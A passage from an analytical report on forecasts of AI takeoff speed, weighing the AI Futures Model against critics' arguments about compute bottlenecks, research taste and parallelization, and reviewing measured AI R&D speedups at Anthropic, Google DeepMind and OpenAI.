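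With diminishing returns, a permanent doubling of research effort has a much smaller effect. If effort was already growing exponentially and β is 0.315, software eventually becomes about nine times as efficient as it would otherwise have been, but its efficiency then grows no faster than before.

Correcting the forecast delayed the arrival of the superhuman coder by about five years, using Lifland's median parameters. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes about two of those years to weaker effects of AI on research before that milestone. These effects were weaker partly because the old model had omitted diminishing returns, and partly because the new estimate of how much AIs help before they can do all the coding was more pessimistic, which included correcting a bug. Another year came from adding experiment compute, which the old timelines model had left out. The critics were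 right about that omission, but it was in the forecast of when the takeoff starts, not how fast it goes.

The error did not affect the takeoff forecast, because its estimates of how many years humans alone would need already allowed for research getting harder. But Lifland told AXRP that the method's biggest weakness was how hard it is even to ask people for such estimates. The new model replaces them with a β fitted to historical data, which can at least be revised when measurements of software progress improve.

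### Taste far beyond the human range

The METR researcher doubted whether taste would keep growing exponentially so far above the human level. In the model, each standard deviation of ability multiplies taste by the same amount, and the best researcher is 3.1 standard deviations above the median and has 3.7 times the taste. At that rate, someone nine standard deviations above the median should find research ideas about 50 (3.7³) times as good as the median researcher's. The METR researcher had no idea whether that was true.

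The SIAR is roughly nine standard deviations above the median. On a normal curve, about one person in ten billion billion is that far above it, so no study of human researchers could check the prediction.

One of the authors replied that the model includes limits to taste, which make its growth slower than exponential in practice. He also cited a survey with 12 responses. If each standard deviation has the same effect, the gain per standard deviation should be the same from the 90th percentile to the top as from the median to the top. The ratio of the two gains was 1.01 if the respondents were thinking of 1,000 researchers, and 0.95 if they were thinking of 100. This somewhat supports the formula for human researchers, but the tenfold gain that AI 2027 expected between SAR and SIAR is outside the range the survey covered.

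The METR researcher also questioned the model's use of the average taste across the company's human researchers, since the best few people may set the direction for everyone else. If so, a human company already gets much of the benefit of its best researchers' judgement, and replacing everyone with AIs whose judgement is equally good would add less. The authors had meant to replace the average but ran out of time. They also left out any benefit from humans and AIs having different strengths.

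A more fundamental objection is that researchers acquire most of their taste by seeing how experiments turn out, as a commenter on Greenblatt and Lifland's thought experiment had already pointed out. A commenter on the new model added that taste also goes out of date as models grow and methods change, so researchers have to rebuild it by trial and error. An AI could get a head start by reading every textbook and interviewing every expert, but it would still need a supply of new results.

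In the model, an AI's taste depends on its effective compute, which is its training compute multiplied by its software efficiency. The number of experiments the company has run affects taste only indirectly, by making software more efficient. If taste instead depends directly on a steady flow of experiments, compute becomes a bottleneck again, because a company with fixed compute can't multiply its taste by 46 without some way to learn much more from each result. More capable AIs might well do that, and the model's slope may already capture some of it. But Lifland's team took the slope from other domains, and if practice took fewer resources in those domains than in frontier AI research, the slope is too steep.

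Some doubts about the model suggest that takeoff could be faster. The METR researcher asked whether a CES function was valid with so much labour and so little compute, since the authors had estimated its parameters by imagining humans with ten times the compute or unlimited help with coding. Superhuman researchers might run the same experiments with fewer chips, or coordinate so well that they lose less efficiency when more of them work in parallel. Lifland agrees that AIs and humans should ideally have different parallelization penalties. He also thinks that a company with abundant labour would move into research that needs less compute. The model doesn't allow for this, so he makes his own takeoff forecast a little faster.

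### Limits on working in parallel

An exponent of 0.5 means each additional coder helps less than the last, but it sets no limit on how many the company can use. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), a report for Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell argues that there is a limit. He gives the example of a project to double a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers join, they can't do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, usually several times over.

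Trammell proposes that useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers themselves or the "parallelization technology" that lets them divide up the work and combine their results. Software for coordinating teams of AI agents is an example. Better technology raises the limit, but developing it is also research. There are three possible outcomes:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the number of effective researchers grows, it never gets in the way, and the usual models are right.
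- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making progress accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell doesn't claim to know which of these applies to AI research, and says hardly anyone has studied it. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a well-defined task, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when the added agents start to duplicate each other's work.

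A limit on the number of useful coders would matter less than it might seem in the AI Futures Model, because the model already puts a low ceiling on the speedup from coding labour. With the values used above, a company that could use only a hundred times as many coders would do research twice as fast as today, compared with about five times as fast if it could use a million times as many. Trammell himself names better research taste as a separate way for AI to accelerate research, and his argument doesn't limit it.

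His point about experiments is more damaging, because a training run consists partly of calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company do more runs at once, but they can't shorten each run indefinitely. Good taste doesn't make a run finish sooner either. The taste loop also needs training runs, because when researchers discover a better algorithm, the company has to train a new model with it before it has AIs with better taste.

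Until August 2026 the AI Futures Model applied software improvements immediately, without simulating the training of the leading model. The August update adds this step, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and a very fast one less likely. Halstead cites the earlier omission as a reason to expect that the model still lacks other sequential steps. In a quarter of his simulations he therefore sets a minimum of six months between full automation of coding and human-level AI in all fields. Kokotajlo had already written in December that he wanted to think more about such bottlenecks, because the model assumed that experiment compute would be the one that mattered.

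### The new takeoff forecasts

The authors now measure takeoff from the automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff. This is an easier milestone than AI 2027's superhuman coder, which also needed a 30-fold advantage in both speed and numbers. The new forecasts therefore cover more AI progress than the old median of about one year did, so comparing the two directly exaggerates how much the authors have changed their minds.

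| Automated coder to superintelligence | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with Lifland's parameters, December 2025 | 26% | 43% | About 5 years |
| Lifland's overall view, December 2025 | 30% | 60% | 2 years |

Kokotajlo's overall median was a year and a half. For a fairer comparison with AI 2027, the authors also ran the new model starting from the superhuman coder milestone. This run gave a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as AI 2027's median.

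Lifland's overall forecast is faster than his model's, mainly because he expects AI to speed up chip design and production and to automate the wider economy. He thinks these effects make superintelligence more likely to arrive within three years, even without a taste-only singularity. His 60% therefore includes these effects, whereas the compute objection is to claims about what better software could do on fixed hardware.

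The forecasts have changed only modestly since then. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made Kokotajlo's forecast takeoff slightly faster. In the AXRP interview, released in August 2026, Lifland still gave a median of two years from the automated coder to superintelligence, with a 20% chance that it takes more than about ten. His median for reaching AI that matches the top human experts at nearly everything was a year and a quarter. The August update then made two changes: simulating training runs, which slows takeoff, and raising Lifland's estimates of taste, which speeds it up. Kokotajlo and Lifland still expect a faster takeoff than the model produces. All the forecasts now assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

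The AI Futures Model's complexity is another reason for caution. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in it, compared with 8 in METR's alternative, and warns that so many parameters make a model harder to understand and more sensitive to its assumptions. Kokotajlo considers the AI Futures Model the best one available, but he trusts it less on how fast takeoff will be than on when it will begin.

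## What speedups have been observed in AI companies

Nobody can observe AI 2027's multipliers directly, because they are relative to a hypothetical company without AI. But by late 2026, when AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies, researchers had found several indirect ways to estimate the speedup.

### Why nobody has measured the multiplier

A randomized trial is the natural way to measure a speedup, and METR ran one in early 2025. METR randomly assigned open-source developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. METR researcher Thomas Kwa explained in a July 2026 note that METR could not run such a trial on later models because developers' preference for working with AI had become too strong.

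Asking people is easier but unreliable, as the developers' mistake shows. In Anthropic's March 2026 survey, the median respondent reported producing four times as much with AI. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that informal reports from Anthropic staff had reached about 12 times by November. METR (2026) had already given an earlier Anthropic survey little weight, citing its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

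Even a good trial would not settle the dispute about compute. The AI 2027 forecast holds compute fixed, but the leading companies keep adding chips, and Kwa estimates the growth at threefold a year. Their progress therefore reflects the combined effect of AI and more chips.

### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. In a note, Kwa examines how much more research each of them was doing. The conclusions are his own, and some of his colleagues disagree with them.

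In his simplest model, a researcher's output rises by a factor of

*U* = *M*^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Here *M* is the growth in code output and β is the share of working time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa puts at half. This is the Cobb-Douglas function again, but combining coding with the rest of a researcher's work instead of labour with compute. The formula assumes that AI doesn't help with the rest of the work. If AI made the rest 1.3 times faster, *U* would be 3.2.

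The answer might seem to depend on σ, which here measures how well extra code can replace a researcher's other work. It hardly does.

| σ | Speedup in each hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

When σ is low, a researcher soon has more code than she can use, so she shifts time to other work. She must code 23 times faster to produce eight times the code in a third of the hours. The extra code is worth less to her, but the hours she saves nearly make up for that. When σ is high, code can replace much of her other work, so she spends most of the day coding and needs only a 4.8-fold speedup to produce the same amount. The lower value of the code and the saved hours almost cancel because *M* happens to be near *e*², or about 7.4. At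 30 times as much code, the choice of σ would matter a good deal.

The eightfold figure rules out the extreme case in which extra code is useless without more of everything else. In that case, even if coding became instant, a researcher who had spent half her time on it could only double her other work, so she would need only twice as much code.

Other objections to the uplift estimate of 2.8 are stronger. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and allowing for that lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Adjusting for the middle of that range reduces the eightfold rise in code to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2. Some of the new code is barely useful, such as diagrams and web interfaces that nobody would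 have written by hand, and people may write it partly because it's fun. Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5.

One reader of the note on the forum LessWrong said their team could test product ideas faster and more cheaply than before, but found good ones about as often. If research works the same way, counting code overstates progress even when all the code is sound.

### From a faster researcher to a faster company

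A company whose researchers work 2.8 times faster doesn't make progress 2.8 times faster, because their experiments still need chips. To convert one into the other, Kwa borrows a rule of Greenblatt's, in which the pace of research is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 multiplies the company's pace by 2.83^0.55, or about 1.8. Doubling its pace would take an uplift of 3.5. Kwa thinks this is probably why Anthropic could say in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling its overall rate of progress.

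The same steps allow a rough comparison with AI 2027, which gave its fictional company a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026. Anthropic's code output in the first quarter was 5.8 times its earlier level. That implies an uplift of 2.4 for each researcher and 1.6 for the company, or 1.4 if AI's code is as wordy as the trial suggested. The estimate depends on many assumptions, so the match with 1.5 is partly luck, but on these figures the scenario was fairly close for one leading company.

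Greenblatt's rule has no ceiling, which makes little difference at this stage, though a critic might object to using the rule for that reason. The next table shows an illustrative calculation using the CES function, with Greenblatt's weight of 0.45 on compute.

| ρ | Pace when researchers are 2.8 times faster | Pace when they are 10 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 times | 3.5 times | None |
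| −0.2 | 1.7 times | 3.1 times | 54 times |
| −0.4 | 1.7 times | 2.7 times | 7 times |
| −1 | 1.6 times | 2.0 times | 2.2 times |

Someone who expects no limit on the research speedup and someone who expects it never to exceed 2.2 times make nearly the same prediction for mid-2026, so even perfect data on Anthropic's speedup in those months would hardly have changed either person's mind.

### Anthropic's progress in the year to October 2026

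Another approach is to look at how fast the models improve instead of studying the researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far. A small team spent 11 weeks with access to internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The public version of its report centres on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

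Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

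The result surprised some experts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts it several months ahead of AI 2027's schedule and reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Anthropic had said in August that the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2", but Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR got 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of the same document.

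METR's 1.9 is not a multiplier in AI 2027's sense, because it covers all progress in capabilities, including the part that comes from larger training runs. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, works backwards from it in three steps:

1. If better software is the reason that total progress has doubled, software must be improving by more than twice its old rate, since it is only one source of progress. She uses a range of 2 to 3 times.
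2. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and compute grows no faster than before, labour must have sped up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the pace for months takes still more labour. Her rough figure is 10 times.

Cotra notes that her figure of 10 is surprisingly close to the 12 that staff report, although such reports are weak support. Her calculation is good evidence for rapid change, but it also illustrates the compute objection. If she is right, Anthropic's researchers work as though they had ten days for every calendar day, yet the company's models improve only twice as fast.

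Her second step assumes that AI was the only thing speeding up the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts this. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in the compute used for research. A company whose researchers have more ideas ready to test has a strong incentive to give them more chips, and Tadepalli assumes that Anthropic increased research compute in proportion to the uplift. Under Greenblatt's rule, labour then accounts for 55% of the effect and compute for 45%. Splitting METR's 80% in this way attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute.

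Suppose that software is improving two to three times faster because labour and research compute both grew by that factor. Without the added compute, the extra labour would have given a speedup of only 2^0.55 to 3^0.55, or about 1.5 to 1.8. AI 2027's multiplier includes only this part because it excludes gains from added compute.

Tadepalli infers the increase in chips from what a sensible company would do, without data on what Anthropic did. If extra compute was expensive or slow to arrive, the company would have added less of it, and more of the speedup would be due to AI. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies publish how they allocate their compute, and gave a first snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. Anthropic could largely settle the matter by publishing a series of such snapshots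 going back to 2025, which would show whether research compute grew with the uplift.

METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic can keep buying chips or move them from other uses, so this finding is only limited evidence against the critics. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks, the part from which outsiders could have learned the most about compute.

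### Google reports no speedup, then a major one

By contrast, Google DeepMind's safety report for *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

Taken at face value, this puts Google's multiplier below the 1.5 that AI 2027 gave for early 2026, even though Google's figure is from more than half a year later. It also suggests that a company can automate parts of its research without making the whole much faster. Kwa's formula depends on how much more code a company produces, and a company could hand nearly all its coding to AI while producing no more code than before.

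Six weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, sounded much more impressed. He told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) points to the four Gemini 4 models that Google released between 13 October and 18 November.

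Both statements may be true. The safety report assessed research up to Argon, the first of the four models, while Kavukcuoglu was talking about all of them. "A major factor" could also mean a speedup of 1.2x or 3x. Faisal's list of what AI does at the lab includes generating training data, which AI 2027's multiplier doesn't count. Google also had more reason to be cautious in a safety report than in a newspaper, because a finding of rapid acceleration might call for stricter safeguards. The safety report deserves more weight because it gives a definite finding, but neither source gives a number to compare with Anthropic's.

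### A test of whether taste saves compute

Most of the speedup so far seems to come from faster engineering. In April 2026 Anthropic said that AI was helping with engineering more than with research judgement. The forecast's multipliers of 250 and 2,000 depend on judgement, so the companies' overall pace is weak evidence about them. A benchmark designed to isolate judgement is better evidence.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests 20 AI models on eight open-ended problems typical of research at leading companies. The model being tested designs experiments and draws conclusions from them, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, implements them. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. The baseline for each problem is the best attempt by a human expert, from a pool of 24 experts with at least two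 assigned to each problem. A model that matches the expert's score with half the experiment compute is defined as having twice the expert's taste.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It matched the experts with less than half as much compute, and each attempt cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

The TasteVal result is the most direct evidence for Kokotajlo and Lifland's main reply to the compute objection, which is that better researchers can make up for missing chips. In this case, a better researcher did. Critics can still dispute how much this would speed up a company's research, because TasteVal treats taste as a multiplier on experiment compute, whereas the AI Futures Model applies it to all research effort. Using that model's illustrative values, 2.3 times the taste makes research 2.3 times faster if taste multiplies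 all research effort, but only about 1.4 times faster if it works like extra chips.

With 24 experts and eight problems, the "best expert" in the human baseline is on average the best of only three people, while a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) has to match the best researcher in a whole company. Opus 5.5 may still be close to that level. The AI Futures Model assumes that the best researcher has 3.7 times the taste of the median one. On the same curve, the best of three people would typically have about 1.4 times the median's taste, which would put Opus 5.5 at about 3.3 times. This is a crude estimate from a score with a wide interval, and it applies only to the sort of taste that the benchmark measures.

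That taste has doubled every 3 months since December 2025 when measured by compute saved, compared with every 14 months before that. Performance measured by final scores kept doubling every 14.6 months. The measures likely differ because an expert's score climbs quickly at first and then levels off. Once a model nears that plateau, a slightly better score corresponds to a great deal of compute. If research at a company levels off in the same way, the three-month figure is the one that matters for the forecast. Otherwise, it exaggerates the gain.

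The experiments are also much smaller than near-frontier ones. An H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second, so the 40 hours of chip time for a problem allow roughly 1.4 × 10^20 operations. A near-frontier experiment that uses 1% of the compute of a 10^27-operation training run is about 70,000 times larger. With 40 hours of chip time, a researcher can try something, see it fail and try again several times. Near-frontier experiments allow only a few tries, as Greenblatt pointed out.

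TasteVal also gives the model its problem, so it doesn't test whether the model would have picked a good one. The evidence on models' ability to choose problems is less favourable. In August 2026 Anthropic published a separate benchmark, called TASTE, which tests how well models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. It has 92 comparisons, with answers based on the preferences of experienced researchers. Other human researchers agree with those preferences about 77% of the time and AI models about 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar split in political economy, where the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published but mostly failed to choose better questions.

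This is a serious gap for the forecast because the survey question behind the jump from 25 to 250 asked about choosing research directions as well as experiments. Even excellent experiments waste compute if they address the wrong problem. But skill at judging proposals is hard to score, since even experienced researchers often disagree, and models may improve at it as quickly as they have at designing experiments.

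### Progress without larger training runs

AI 2027's forecast assumes no larger training runs and no additional compute for experiments. No company has operated without adding compute for experiments, but Anthropic seems to have come fairly close to operating without larger training runs.

Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), pointed out that the claim about training would still be true if the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, had taken more. Even so, Anthropic doubled its rate of progress while many of its training runs stayed small, which is good evidence that software can improve quickly without ever larger runs.

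OpenAI's figures also show an acceleration. In November it published how well 13 of its models predicted text from its codebase before the later stages of training. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the prediction error, or loss, has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Loss figures alone don't show how much of the improvement came from better algorithms and how much from larger training runs, so they support the forecast less strongly than Anthropic's experience does.

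*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) says it is plausible that today's base models are already good enough for further training on top of them to produce an SAR.

Critics can point out that Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. On their reading, Anthropic's algorithmic progress came from experiments, which it could run because its supply of chips kept growing and its training runs used only part of that supply. Its experience would then confirm that large training runs matter less than people thought, but compute for experiments would still be a bottleneck.

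Kokotajlo and Lifland can agree with Kaplan that compute is important. In the CES function, Kaplan's point is about α, the weight on compute, and the AI Futures Model already gives compute about twice the weight of coding labour. The ceiling also depends on ρ, which determines how well labour can replace chips once a company can't get any more of them. Anthropic can still get more chips, so its experience doesn't test this.
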